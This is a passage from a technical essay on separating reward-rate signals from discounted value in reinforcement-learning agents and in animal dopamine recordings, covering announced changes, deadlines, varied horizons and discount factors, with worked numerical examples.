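The order of contexts can also help an agent predict future rewards when the contexts end at random times. For example, three contexts might have reward rates of 1, 2 and 3, and each might end with probability 0.01 per step. If they always repeat in the order 1, 2, 3, the context with a rate of 2 has a value of 214, because a richer one comes next. In the order 3, 2, 1, its value is 186. A running average with β = 0.01 shows the opposite pattern. In the same context, it averages 1.86 in the rising order and 2.14 in the falling order, because it still includes rewards from the previous context. This design needs no cue or countdown, but the agent has to learn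 the order.

### Surprise, uncertainty and changes of policy

A change in reward rate usually alters other quantities inside the agent, such as surprise, and a probe may pick those up instead of an estimate of the rate. In the one-state task, the temporal-difference error, which measures surprise, is δ = R − (1−γ)V, so adding it to the scaled value, (1−γ)V, gives exactly the latest reward. Just after the reward switches from 1 to 2, the scaled value is still 1 and δ is 1. A probe that adds them gives the new rate immediately, even if the agent keeps no estimate of it.

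To check for this, the researcher can include surprises that don't change the reward rate, such as a single reward of 2 in a poor context. If the agent has learned that such bonuses are one-off events, neither value nor the context should change, so a jump in the probe's reading would point to surprise. Switching the rate in both directions also helps, because the size of the surprise is the same whether the rate rises or falls. An announced change raises a similar problem at the cue, when value jumps and produces its own error. Sampling later in the countdown avoids most of this.

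Uncertainty about the current context can produce the same discounted value as an announced change. An agent that thinks the poor and rich contexts are equally likely has an expected rate of 1.5 and a value of 150. An agent that is certain of a switch in 69 steps also has a value of 150, but its current rate is 1. Uncertainty can also change how fast an agent learns, as in the volatile episodes that Wang and colleagues studied. *Distinct value computations support rapid sequential decisions* (Mah, Schiereck and colleagues, 2023) models part of the behaviour of rats with a running average that updates faster when the animal's beliefs about the block are changing. Such an average can jump at a switch even if it uses only past rewards.

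A visible signal for the current context removes uncertainty about which context it is, but the network will also represent the signal, and a probe could decode the reward rate from that representation. Experimenters can check whether the probe depends on the signals' appearance by using several signals for each context and testing the probe on signals left out of its training.

The reward rate and value are both defined for a particular policy, so a change of policy can change both. *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) studied agents that learn to adjust their own training settings. Reward dropped after each task switch, and agents that had information about recent reward responded by strongly adjusting the setting that controls how random their choices are. A recurrent agent with frozen weights can also explore more after a switch, since its choices depend on its activity.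 While it explores, it may earn less than the context's usual rate, so a researcher who labels every step of the block with that rate trains the probe on the wrong target.

Hennig and colleagues avoided this by giving rewards that didn't depend on what the network did. If actions do affect rewards, a researcher with a simulated agent can save the full state of the agent and environment at a given step and run many copies forward from there. The average discounted sum of rewards over these runs is the true value at that step, including the effects of exploration. To find the reward rate of the current context, the researcher can do a second set of runs without further switches and measure the rate after the agent's behaviour has settled.

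Announcements can also change the policy. An agent that expects a rich period in 69 steps might stop working for small rewards and move closer to where the large ones will appear. Its current reward rate then falls as its value rises, which makes the two easier to tell apart. But the current rate is no longer 1, so the researcher has to measure it during the countdown.

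## What block experiments in animals have found

Like researchers who probe networks, neuroscientists who record from animals have trouble telling reward rate from value, because the two usually rise together in richer blocks of trials. They measure a brain signal while an animal works through richer and poorer blocks, then use regression to test which of the two the signal follows.

Most of this work concerns dopamine. One theory is that short bursts of dopamine carry temporal-difference errors, which depend on value. Another is that dopamine's background level carries the average reward rate.

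### Minutes and seconds

*Dissociable dopamine dynamics for learning and motivation* (Mohebi, Pettibone and colleagues, 2019) describes a task in which a rat pokes its nose into a lit port, waits for a burst of noise and then chooses the port to the left or right. Each side gives a sugar pellet with its own probability, typically 10%, 50% or 90%, and these probabilities change without warning after a few dozen trials. A click signals that a pellet has arrived. Rats start trials sooner when more of their recent trials have been rewarded.

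Their laboratory had already used this task in a 2016 experiment that measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain region involved in motivation. One method was microdialysis, in which a probe continuously samples fluid from the brain. Six rats provided 444 one-minute samples. Reward rate explained 15% of the variance in dopamine and was more strongly related to dopamine than to any of the other 18 substances measured. The number of trials a rat attempted explained no additional variance in dopamine.

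The other method was fast-scan cyclic voltammetry, which measures dopamine at an electrode ten times per second. In six rats, dopamine rose in steps during a trial as the rat got closer to a possible reward. The experimenters compared these measurements with a model that learns discounted values (γ = 0.95). In every rat, dopamine correlated more strongly with the model's value than with its temporal-difference error. They did not test reward rate as a rival explanation at this timescale.

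Dopamine therefore followed reward rate over minutes and discounted value over seconds. The experimenters argued that a single value signal could produce both results, as it does in a simplified version of the task. Each trial takes 16 seconds and can give a reward only at the end, with probability 0.5 in poor blocks and 0.9 in rich ones. If γ is 0.95 per second, value rises over a trial from 0.41 to 0.89 in a poor block and from 0.74 to 1.61 in a rich one. The correlation between value and the block's reward rate is 0.76 when value is sampled every second. It rises to 0.999 when value is averaged over each minute, because averaging removes nearly all the variation within trials.

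Voltammetry mainly picks up centred value, the differences between states, whereas microdialysis mainly picks up the offset. Voltammetry readings drift over minutes, so experimenters usually measure each change relative to a baseline taken shortly before the trial's main events. This removes the drift, but it also removes anything else that stays constant during a trial, including the offset.

A single value signal would produce both of the 2016 results, but so would two separate signals. If some dopamine release followed the reward rate and the rest followed centred value, their sum could equal discounted value exactly.

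The experimenters also looked at pairs of rewarded trials about 11 seconds apart on average, close enough that drift mattered little. When the first reward was relatively unexpected, baseline dopamine was higher before the second trial than before the first, while the peak after the click stayed about the same. If dopamine carried only temporal-difference errors, the baseline should have stayed the same and the peak should have fallen. But a running average of reward would also have risen after the first reward, so the higher baseline doesn't favour value over reward rate.

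### The cost of a delay

The theory that links background dopamine to average reward starts from the cost of time. Lloyd and Dayan (2015), in *Tamping Ramping*, describe a model of an animal that chooses how quickly to press a lever. Pressing after a delay of τ costs a/τ in effort, where a is a constant, so fast presses are expensive. Waiting costs ρτ, the reward the animal could have earned in that time. The total is smallest at

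τ = √(a/ρ),

so an animal should halve its delay when the reward rate quadruples. In this theory, background dopamine signals ρ and so sets the pace of work.

Lloyd and Dayan propose that a signal resembling average reward can also arise in a discounted model. Suppose an animal expects discounted value V once it has acted. Waiting one more step reduces this to γV, a loss of (1−γ)V. This loss replaces the average reward rate, ρ, in the formula for the best delay, at least when delays are short compared with the horizon. In a stationary environment with γ close to 1, (1−γ)V and ρ are almost equal. We should therefore expect an animal to work faster in rich blocks whether it tracks its reward rate or only discounted value.

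Changing dopamine directly doesn't distinguish between the two quantities either. In the 2016 experiment, a brief burst of artificial stimulation at the start of a trial made rats that were not already engaged in the task begin sooner, with a median delay of 2.16 seconds instead of 2.64. This is evidence that dopamine affects the decision to start work, but an animal should start sooner whether its estimated reward rate or its scaled value goes up.

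The two signals do differ within a trial. In the 16-second example, scaled value starts 34% below the reward rate and ends 43% above it. Lloyd and Dayan use their discounted model to explain an experiment by Howe and colleagues, in which dopamine rose gradually as rats ran through a maze towards food. When a rat paused, dopamine tracked the rat's distance from the goal. Dopamine peaked higher for larger rewards, but at about the same level in short and long mazes.

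A constant reward rate can't produce such a ramp, so some of the signal must depend on how close the reward is. But Howe and colleagues also used voltammetry, and a steady signal for reward rate would have been hard to see beneath the ramp. Lloyd and Dayan also consider other causes for dopamine ramps, including an animal's uncertainty about when it will act and a direct effect of dopamine on decisions.

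### Where dopamine follows reward rate

If dopamine broadcast one reward-rate signal to the whole forebrain, it should follow reward rate wherever it is released. Mohebi and colleagues tested this with microdialysis at 51 probe locations in 12 rats. They found this relation in the core of the nucleus accumbens and in the ventral prelimbic cortex, a part of the frontal cortex, but not in the accumbens shell, the dorsomedial striatum or neighbouring parts of the frontal cortex.

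When blocks changed, dopamine in the accumbens core moved in the same direction as the reward rate, across 25 changes that raised the rate and 33 that lowered it. The changes were unannounced, so only a difference in learning speed could distinguish a running average from value. The analysis grouped samples into three-minute periods, which would hide all but large differences in learning speed.

A third set of recordings covered both timescales with one method, using dLight, an engineered protein that glows more brightly when dopamine binds to it, at ten sites in the accumbens of seven rats. In one-minute averages, the signal followed reward rate, as in microdialysis. At full resolution, it fluctuated rapidly within and between trials, and in all ten sessions it correlated more strongly with the value from a learning model than with either reward rate or the temporal-difference error. Mohebi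 and colleagues conclude that there is no separate slow dopamine signal for reward rate, though they allow that cells receiving dopamine might compute such an average later.

This is stronger evidence for value than the 2016 voltammetry, because reward rate was one of the candidates and the method did not have to discard slow changes. But comparing correlations one at a time can't rule out an additional rate signal. If dopamine in the 16-second example equals value plus a second copy of the offset, its correlation is 0.95 with value and 0.92 with reward rate. The correlation with value is higher even though the signal contains a separate component that follows only the rate.

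A regression with both predictors would detect that component, since their correlation of 0.76 in the example gives a variance inflation factor of only 2.4. The overlap may be greater in the real data, because the experimenters chose the time constant of the running average to match how quickly each rat started its trials, and the value model in the 2016 study had been tuned to the same behaviour. Such a regression would also assume a single discount factor, although dopamine neurons may have different ones.

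Mohebi and colleagues also recorded from 27 identified dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, which supplies most of the dopamine in the accumbens core. None of them changed its firing rate significantly between high-reward and low-reward blocks, although dopamine release in the accumbens core did track the reward rate. The neurons fired in bursts at informative cues, and they responded more strongly to a reward click when recent rewards had been scarce, as expected if the bursts signal temporal-difference errors. The experimenters conclude that mechanisms within the accumbens adjust dopamine release independently of firing.

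### Starting a trial and waiting for a reward

Behaviour can also reveal more than one estimate. Mah and colleagues trained 291 rats, for a median of 33,493 trials each, on a task in which a tone indicated how much water was on offer. The rat could wait for the water, which came after an unpredictable delay, or give up and start another trial. Low blocks offered 5, 10 or 20 microlitres, high blocks offered 20, 40 or 80, and mixed blocks offered all five amounts. Each block lasted 40 completed trials, and no cue marked the change to a new block.

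All blocks included the 20-microlitre offer, so the experimenters could compare responses to the same reward in different contexts. Rats waited about 10% less time for it in high blocks than in low ones. They also started trials sooner in high blocks.

In mixed blocks, waiting times settled at the same level whether the previous block had been high or low, but the time to start a trial still depended on which it had been. The previous offer significantly affected how soon the next trial began in 256 of the 291 rats, but it significantly affected waiting time in only 38. Across rats, the timescale over which past rewards affected one behaviour was unrelated to the timescale for the other.

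Mah and colleagues explain this with two estimates of how rewarding the environment is. In their model, rats decide how long to wait by inferring which kind of block they are in and using a fixed estimate for that kind of block. To decide when to start a trial, they use a running average of past offers, which updates faster when their beliefs about the block are changing.

The experiment separates two ways of estimating how good a context is, a fixed estimate for each block and a running average. Either could produce a value or a reward rate, so the result isn't evidence that rats estimate the two separately. The fixed estimate for a block could be its reward rate or its scaled value. The running average could be a discounted critic that doesn't distinguish between blocks, since such a critic computes a running average multiplied by a constant. Mah and colleagues describe the effect of past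 rewards on starting times as consistent with temporal-difference learning.

The results do limit what kind of value could be involved. Suppose a rat knows that it is in a mixed block, and the previous block does not help predict what follows the mixed block. Expected future rewards and their discounted value are then the same whichever block came before. Starting times that depend on the previous block must therefore come from an estimate that lags behind the inference shown by the rat's waiting times.

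The fixed block length might allow a further test, since discounted value should change before a switch that a rat can foresee. The test would work only if rats can count 40 trials and look far enough ahead.

### Value and reward rate in one regression

*Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton, 2024) included both value and reward rate in the same analysis. Mice chose between left and right, and each choice led to one of two further ports, up or down. For example, left might lead to the up port on 80% of trials and to the down port on the other 20%. The chances of reward at the two ports changed in blocks, with three possible settings: 80% and 20%, 50% and 50%, or 20% and 80%.

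This design largely separates value from reward rate. When the good port changes from up to down, the value of each port changes but the best achievable reward rate does not. Chance also sometimes sends a mouse to the worse port in the middle of a successful run. If the three kinds of block are equally common and a mouse always makes the better choice, it earns a reward on 68% of trials in the unequal blocks and 50% in the equal ones. The correlation between the chance of reward at the port it has just reached and the reward rate of the block is then about 0.40. This gives a variance inflation factor of 1.2, which is too low to cause problems in a regression.

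The experimenters recorded calcium, an indirect measure of neural activity, in dopamine cell bodies in the ventral tegmental area and in their fibres in the accumbens and dorsomedial striatum. They fitted a regression for each moment of the trial that included the value of the chosen action, the value of the port reached, the outcome, the direction of movement and a running average of reward over roughly the last eight trials.

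Value and reward rate affected the signal with different time courses. In the accumbens, a high-value port raised the signal when the mouse learned which port it had reached and lowered it when the outcome came. This pattern is expected of a temporal-difference error, which adds the new state's value and then subtracts it one step later. A higher reward rate raised the signal throughout the trial in all three regions, with little change at particular events. Time constants of 5 to 15 trials gave similar results.

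The temporal-difference error should be slightly lower in a rich period because, as shown earlier, the offset contributes −ρ to the discounted error. The recordings instead show a positive effect of reward rate, which suggests a second component alongside the error.

It is less certain that this component is a reward-rate estimate. The value predictors came from a model that tracks the chance of reward at each port, so they mainly reflect the value of the current trial. A discounted value with a horizon of many trials would also include later rewards, whose expected total rises with the reward rate. The regression would assign this part of value to the running average, because no other predictor represents it. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues thus separate the value of the current trial from recent reward, but not reward rate from long-horizon value.

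Blanco-Pozo and colleagues found an effect of reward rate in the cell bodies of dopamine neurons, whereas Mohebi and colleagues found no change in firing between blocks. The studies used different species, tasks and measures, and only one accounted for value and outcome in the same regression, so it isn't clear which difference explains the discrepancy. The results for dopamine release do match. As in the microdialysis map, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues found the rate effect in the accumbens but almost none in the dorsomedial striatum.

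### Changing the rewards elsewhere

Another way to weaken the link is to change the reward rate while keeping the rewards at one location the same. In *Reward-reset interval timing drives patch foraging decisions through neural state transitions*, Sutlief, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let mice move between two ports. One was a patch where water became less likely the longer the mouse stayed. The other gave four rewards over five seconds in rich blocks and over ten seconds in poor blocks. The patch followed the same schedule in both kinds of block.

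Mice stayed longer in the patch during blocks when the other port was poor, as the marginal value theorem predicts. In those blocks, each reward in the patch produced a larger dopamine response in the dorsomedial striatum. Responses were also larger for rewards late in a visit, when rewards were less likely, which is consistent with a prediction error.

This design separates the two quantities well for an agent with a very short horizon, because early in a visit the value of the patch barely depends on the other port. With a longer horizon, discounted value includes the next visit to the other port, so it also rises with the reward rate. The recorded responses don't distinguish between the two, because both the discounted and the average-reward error contain the −ρ term and should be smaller in rich blocks. For a brief time step, this term is tiny compared with a single reward, so the difference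 between blocks may have another cause, such as the mice's expectations about how long they would stay.

### Success and reward in monkeys

Murray, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales*, measured dopamine with voltammetry at 37 sites in two monkeys. The monkeys earned juice or another liquid by looking at a target and holding their gaze there for a few seconds. Targets on one side gave a large reward and targets on the other side gave a small one, and the sides swapped after a block of trials. The monkeys' success rate drifted up and down over tens of trials, which the experimenters interpret as a slowly changing internal state.

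A higher success rate also means a higher reward rate. The experimenters separated the two using the two reward sizes, since a run of successes on small-reward trials earns less than a run on large-reward trials. They classified trials by whether the surrounding success rate was high or low, did the same for reward rate, and counted the cases in which dopamine differed significantly. Each case is one recording site in one session.

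| Region and monkey | Differs with success rate | Differs with reward rate |
|---|---|---|
| Caudate nucleus, monkey T | 20 of 38 | 10 of 38 |
| Caudate nucleus, monkey P | 10 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Putamen, monkey T | 17 of 41 | 17 of 41 |
| Putamen, monkey P | 5 of 25 | 14 of 25 |

In the caudate nucleus, a part of the striatum involved in eye movements, success rate affected dopamine twice as often as reward rate did. This did not hold in the putamen, a neighbouring part more involved in body movements.

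Using two reward sizes makes success and reward less correlated, but they remain closely related. Suppose a monkey succeeds on 70% of trials in bad periods and 90% in good ones, and the large reward is three times the small one and equally common. The correlation between the number of successes and the total reward is then 0.75 over 10 trials, 0.87 over 50 and 0.92 over 100. Dopamine in the caudate differed most clearly with windows of about 50 trials, where the correlation is already high. The counts are also a rough comparison, because the 38 cases in monkey T came from seven sites recorded repeatedly, and because an effect can be significant for one variable and narrowly miss significance for the other without the two effects differing reliably.

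This comparison also doesn't involve discounted value, although the task would allow one that does. The target signals whether the trial offers a large or small reward, which varies from trial to trial while the recent reward rate hardly changes. Dopamine depended on reward size at 17 of the 37 sites. A regression that includes both reward size and reward rate would separate the value of the current trial from the rate, as in the two-step task.

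Murray and colleagues compared windows before and after each trial and found that dopamine in the caudate was related to future success at 11 of 16 sites and to past success at only 3. A running average on its own should be related more strongly to past success. Value could rise early if a monkey can tell that it is about to do well, but the next 50 trials take several minutes, and value would reflect them only with a very long horizon. It is also possible that higher dopamine, or whatever raises it, makes the monkey perform better afterwards. The relation to future success would then not require any estimate of reward.

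## Known deadlines and varied horizons

A known deadline works like an announced drop in reward rate to zero. As the deadline approaches, the agent has less reward left to collect, so value falls, but the reward per step can stay the same until the end.

### Value with τ steps left

Suppose rewards stop for good after τ more steps, and the agent keeps the policy it would follow without a deadline. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write ordinary discounted value as the discounted rewards of the next τ steps plus γ^τ times the value of the state the agent is in by then. A deadline removes the second part, which leaves

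V(s, τ) = V(s) − γ^τ E[V(S_τ)],

where S_τ is the state after τ steps. Each ordinary value is the offset ρ/(1−γ) plus a centred value h, so

V(s, τ) = ρ(1−γ^τ)/(1−γ) + h(s) − γ^τ E[h(S_τ)].

The first term is the same in every state, and the other two make up a state term, which averages zero over the stationary distribution. The fraction (1−γ^τ)/(1−γ) is the sum 1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1), which approaches τ as γ approaches 1, so without discounting, value is ρτ plus a state term.

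The table gives the first term for γ = 0.99.

| Steps left | Value, reward rate 1 | Value, reward rate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.3 | 198.7 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 126.8 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

The reward per step is 1 throughout the middle column and 2 throughout the right one. The state term matters most near the end. In the three-state loop that gives a reward of 3 per lap, the values with ten steps left are 11.48 in A, 8.56 in B and 8.65 in C, which average 9.56. With one step left, they are 3 in A and 0 in B and C.

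A deadline τ steps away lowers average value by a fraction γ^τ, so it has to be fairly close to have much effect. At γ = 0.99, value is down by 10% with 229 steps left and by half with 69 steps left. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a similar calculation for the opposite purpose, to work out how far to extend training episodes so that the rewards lost beyond the cutoff are negligible.

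### Crossing reward rate with time remaining

Suppose a researcher uses two contexts with reward rates of 1 and 2, and samples each equally often with 10, 100 and 500 steps left. At γ = 0.99, the correlation between value and reward rate is 0.44 and the variance inflation factor is 1.2, with or without the state term for the three-state loops. For an agent that doesn't discount, the correlation is 0.29. At γ = 0.9 it is still 0.86, because deadlines 100 and 500 steps away hardly affect value.

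A known deadline helps separate value from reward rate only if the deadline varies. At any single deadline τ, value is a constant times the reward rate, plus a state term. Without the state term, the correlation between value and reward rate would be 1. In the three-state loops at γ = 0.99, the state term lowers the correlation only to 0.91 at τ = 10, and the correlation is above 0.998 at τ = 100 and τ = 500.

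The deadline must also vary independently of the reward rate. If poor episodes always have 10 steps left and rich ones 500, the discounted values are 9.6 and 198.7, and the correlation between value and reward rate is 1. Swapping the deadlines gives values of 99.3 in the poor context and 19.1 in the rich one, for a correlation of −1.

The agent already passes through many values of τ in an ordinary episode. Pooling every step gives a correlation of 0.72 for 500-step episodes and 0.55 for 100-step episodes. But averaging over whole episodes of equal length brings the correlation back to 1, as block averages did.

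The design also provides pairs of moments with nearly equal value but different reward rates. Value is 63.4 in the poor context with 100 steps left and 63.5 in the rich context with 38 left. Suppose the researcher trains a linear probe for reward rate in long blocks without a deadline. The probe will read about 0.63 at both moments if it relies on value, but 1 in the poor context and 2 in the rich context if it relies on reward rate. With the noise level assumed in the earlier tests, a few readings at each kind of moment are enough to tell which one the probe relies on.

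A deadline can't distinguish between different kinds of rate signal, however, because the true reward rate, a running average of past rewards and the agent's belief about its context all stay the same during the countdown. Separating them still requires lucky streaks or unannounced switches.

### What the agent learns about the time limit

Value falls before a deadline only if the agent has information that the deadline is coming and its training treats the deadline as the end of the task. Many experiments meet neither condition. Researchers often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps only to reset the environment, even though the task could continue.

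Pardo and colleagues compare three ways to train a critic on such episodes. The methods differ in whether the critic receives the time remaining as input and whether it bootstraps at the time limit, which means using its own value estimate of the last state in place of later rewards.

A time-aware critic receives the time remaining as an input and counts no rewards after the time limit. A standard critic also counts no rewards after the limit, but it doesn't receive the time remaining. A third kind doesn't receive it either, but bootstraps at the limit as though the episode had continued, a method called partial-episode bootstrapping.

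In a task with one state, a reward of 1 per step, a limit of 100 steps and γ = 0.99, the critics settle at these values if they learn by one-step temporal-difference updates.

| Steps left | Reward per step | Time-aware critic | Standard critic | Critic that bootstraps at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 63.4 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 10 | 1 | 9.6 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50.3 | 100 |

The standard critic must assign the same value c to every step. One step in 100 is the last, so c converges to the solution of c = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × c, which is 50.3. This is higher than 37.2, the average of the true values over the episode, because the critic bootstraps from its own overestimate even near the end.

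Only the time-aware critic gives a usable test. The values of the other two critics stay constant throughout the episode and are proportional to the reward rate, so they remain collinear with it.

Pardo and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. They used PPO, a common deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, to balance a simulated pole for up to 1,000 steps. The time-aware agent learned values that fell towards the end, exponentially with discounting and linearly without it. The standard agent slowly learned a constant value. The task is close to the one-state example because a balanced pole earns the same reward at every step. They plotted the critics' value estimates but didn't probe the networks for reward rate, which would also have required a second version of the task with a different reward.

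Their small grid task shows how far off the standard critic can be. The agent has three steps to reach a goal worth 50 or another worth 20, and each move costs 1. With γ = 0.99, their formula gives the standard critic a value of 31.3 two moves from the larger goal. The true value there is 47.5 if the agent has at least two steps left, but 0 if it has only one, because the best it can do then is stay put.

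The time-aware agent learned to stay put when it had too little time to reach a goal. The standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. The agent that bootstraps at the time limit headed for the more rewarding goal, which is the best policy without a limit.

Across 19 simulated control tasks, adding the time remaining to the agent's input significantly improved PPO's performance and stability. With γ = 1, the standard agent's training often broke down. In tasks without a natural end, bootstrapping at the time limit worked much better than the standard method. A simulated hopping robot trained this way in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. This is useful for building robots, but it means that the critic's value estimates don't account for the deadline.

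A researcher therefore needs to check how the training code handles time limits. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used library of environments that distinguishes termination from truncation. The value after the last state is zero under termination, while under truncation the agent uses an estimate of the last state's value. The library's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, didn't separate the two clearly. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the distinction standard practice for the kind of algorithm it uses, and the software described in *rl-triton* (2026) builds it in. The deadline test requires the time limit to count as termination.

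### Varied horizons without a deadline

A critic can also learn to add up only the next H rewards in a task that never ends. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, give the critic one value head for each number of steps h from 1 to H. Each head learns from the one with the next shorter horizon:

Vʰ(S) ← Vʰ(S) + α[R + γVʰ⁻¹(S′) − Vʰ(S)],

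where V⁰ is always zero. No head bootstraps from itself, which makes learning more stable. In a simulated lunar landing task, they trained a network whose heads, with horizons of up to 64 steps, shared the same hidden layers. In an episode they sampled afterwards, its estimates matched the actual returns fairly well.

The earlier formula gives the average value of each head, with h in place of τ. A single head therefore doesn't separate value from reward rate, because its horizon never changes. It can even make the two harder to tell apart. In the three-state loops, a head that sums three rewards without discounting covers exactly one lap, so its value is 3ρ in every state. The state term is then zero, and the correlation between value and reward rate is exactly 1.

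Several heads together can reveal the reward rate even if the network has no separate estimate of it. De Asis and colleagues point out that the difference between the values of two successive heads is the expected reward at a single future step. If that step is much further away than the mixing time, the expected reward is close to ρ from any state. A linear probe on the shared layer can learn this subtraction, so it could find a reward rate that the network never computes. De Asis and colleagues also show how to train a head to estimate the average of the next h rewards directly, which would give the network an explicit reward-rate estimate based on expected rather than past rewards.

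A researcher could use horizons as a test by training one value output that receives the horizon H as an input, then varying H independently of the context. The task continues as usual, so the agent has no end to prepare for. With γ = 0.99 and horizons of 10, 100 and 500, the correlation between value and reward rate is again 0.44.

The policy still has to stay the same for all values of H, but if the agent chooses the best actions for each horizon, each horizon has its own policy. De Asis and colleagues compared these policies in 1,000 random grid worlds and found that most of the disagreement with the 64-step policy came from short horizons. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) uses their method to evaluate a given policy over different horizons, as this test requires.

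### Random episode lengths

An episode can also end at random, with probability q after every step. This acts as extra discounting, because a discount factor can represent a chance of survival. The effective discount factor is γ(1−q), so the average value is ρ/(1−γ(1−q)). At γ = 0.99 and q = 0.01, this is 50.3ρ, the same as for the standard critic with a 100-step limit. That critic's inputs don't include the time, so the limit affects its value estimates like a 1% chance of ending at every step.

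Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, trace this equivalence to work from 1970 and caution that it holds only for expected reward, so learning from finite samples may differ.

As with random switches between contexts, the researcher has to vary q between sessions, and the agent must know which kind of session it is in. When q values of 0, 0.01 and 0.1 are each paired with reward rates of 1 and 2, the correlation falls to 0.41. The agent can't foresee exactly when a session will end, so it has no reason to behave differently just before the end. It may still prefer quicker rewards throughout sessions with a high q, as it would with a lower discount factor.

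Other distributions of episode length can make value change during an episode. Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, study agents that know or estimate the distribution of episode lengths but don't know how long the current episode will last. They show that the reward at step h is then weighted by the probability that the episode lasts at least h steps.

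Suppose half of all episodes last 10 steps and the other half 190, with a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99. After nine steps, the agent has either 1 or 181 steps left, and its discounted value is 42.4. If the episode continues past the tenth step, the agent knows it has 180 steps left, and its discounted value jumps to 83.6, while the reward rate stays at 1. This test requires the agent to keep track of how many steps have passed.

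### Defining the reward rate in an episode

Dewanto and Gallagher noted that the long-run reward rate is zero when episodes end, which suggests that the rate is not meaningful for such tasks. Average-reward algorithms generally assume that a task never ends. *RVI-SAC* (2024) adapts one to walking tasks, where a fall ends the episode, by resetting the environment and penalizing the agent after each fall.

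Repeated episodes have a long-run reward rate. *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, 2020) treats the whole series of episodes as one endless process and proves that this process has a unique stationary distribution under any policy, as long as the average episode length is finite.

This rate is still the wrong target for a probe. If rich and poor episodes alternate at random, both have the same rate. If each context has its own series, the rate can depend on the deadline. In Huang's model, the terminal state takes up a step of its own. If that step gives no reward, the rate is 0.91 for episodes with ten rewards of 1 and 0.99 for episodes with a hundred.

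Random endings can also make the reward rate proportional to discounted value. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) shows that if an environment returns to its starting state with probability 1−γ at every step, its long-run reward rate is exactly 1−γ times the discounted value of that starting state without resets. A researcher who used this rate as the target would restore the relation she was trying to break.

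The target should therefore be the recent reward rate within the current episode. The researcher can let each episode run for 300 steps before announcing how many are left, so that the agent has time to estimate this rate. After 300 steps, a running average with a step size of 0.01 has moved 95% of the way from its old value to the current rate.

### Changes in behaviour near the end

A deadline can also change what the agent does, and therefore the true reward rate. Pardo and colleagues designed a task to show this, in which the agent can wait, which gives no reward, or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1, but every step in the trap gives a reward of -1. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump, so the reward is 0 on every step before the last and 1 on the last.

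In another of their tasks, a car behind a slow queue can stay in line or overtake, which is faster but has a 10% chance of a crash. How often the time-aware agent overtook depended on the time remaining and its distance from the exit. Their time-aware hopping agent, trained with a 300-step limit, learned to throw itself forward at the last moment to gain distance. Towers and colleagues describe a racing car that can cross the finish line heading for a crash without penalty, because the race ends before the crash happens.

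The researcher can use the same controls as for announced changes, either choosing a task in which actions don't affect rewards or measuring the actual reward per step at each τ. She can also leave out the last steps, where behaviour is likely to change most. The pair with 100 and 38 steps left avoids those steps, provided the agent hasn't changed its behaviour by the time 38 steps are left.

### Separating value from a clock

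A time-aware agent needs some record of the time remaining, and a probe may use it. Suppose the agent's activity contains only value and three units that signal whether 10, 100 or 500 steps are left. In the crossed design with γ = 0.99, a linear probe for reward rate has an R² of 0.20 if it uses value alone but 0.71 if it also uses the three units. A nonlinear probe with the same inputs can recover the reward rate exactly by dividing value by what the value would be at that τ if the reward rate were 1. As with announced changes, the researcher should therefore train the probe in blocks without a countdown.

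The clock can still affect such a probe by accident if the activity that encodes time overlaps with the direction the probe uses. Comparing the two contexts helps to detect this, because a clock signal that only adds to the probe's reading would shift it by the same amount in both. With 100 steps left, a value-based reading is instead 0.37 lower than without a deadline in the poor context and 0.73 lower in the rich one.

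An agent may still be able to track time after the time remaining is removed from its input. Pardo and colleagues note that it can count steps itself if the limit never varies, and that observations such as distance travelled can also reveal the time. Announcing the deadline after a run-in of varying length makes elapsed time a poor guide to the time remaining.

A stronger control is a second countdown that leads to a harmless event, such as a change of background colour, after which rewards continue as before. The agent should see both countdowns during training, with a cue showing which one is running. A clock signal would change the same way during both, but value should fall only before the real deadline. The episodes of 10 or 190 steps offer another check, because value jumps up when the tenth step passes and a clock signal does not.

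## Changing the discount factor of one agent

A researcher can also change the discount factor γ without changing the environment. If the policy stays the same, so does the reward rate ρ, but raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the value offset ρ/(1−γ) by ten. The table shows this for contexts with reward rates of 1 and 2, ignoring centred value. Its last column gives the readings of a linear reward-rate probe that was trained at γ = 0.99 and relies entirely on value.

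| Discount factor | Reward rate | Value | Reading of the value-based probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 200 | 2 |

If all four conditions are equally common, the correlation between value and reward rate is 0.36 and the variance inflation factor is 1.15. At either discount factor alone, the two are as closely related as before, so the researcher has to compare across discount factors. At γ = 0.9, a probe that relies on reward rate would still give readings of 1 and 2. With the noise level assumed in the earlier tests, one reading is enough to distinguish it from a probe that relies on value.

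The prediction assumes that the agent's activity encodes value in units of reward. If it encodes scaled value instead, the tenfold change disappears. In the three-state loops, scaled value pooled over both discount factors correlates at 0.98 with reward rate. A probe that relies on scaled value would therefore be mistaken for a reward-rate probe unless the researcher also compared states within a loop.

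### Training separate agents

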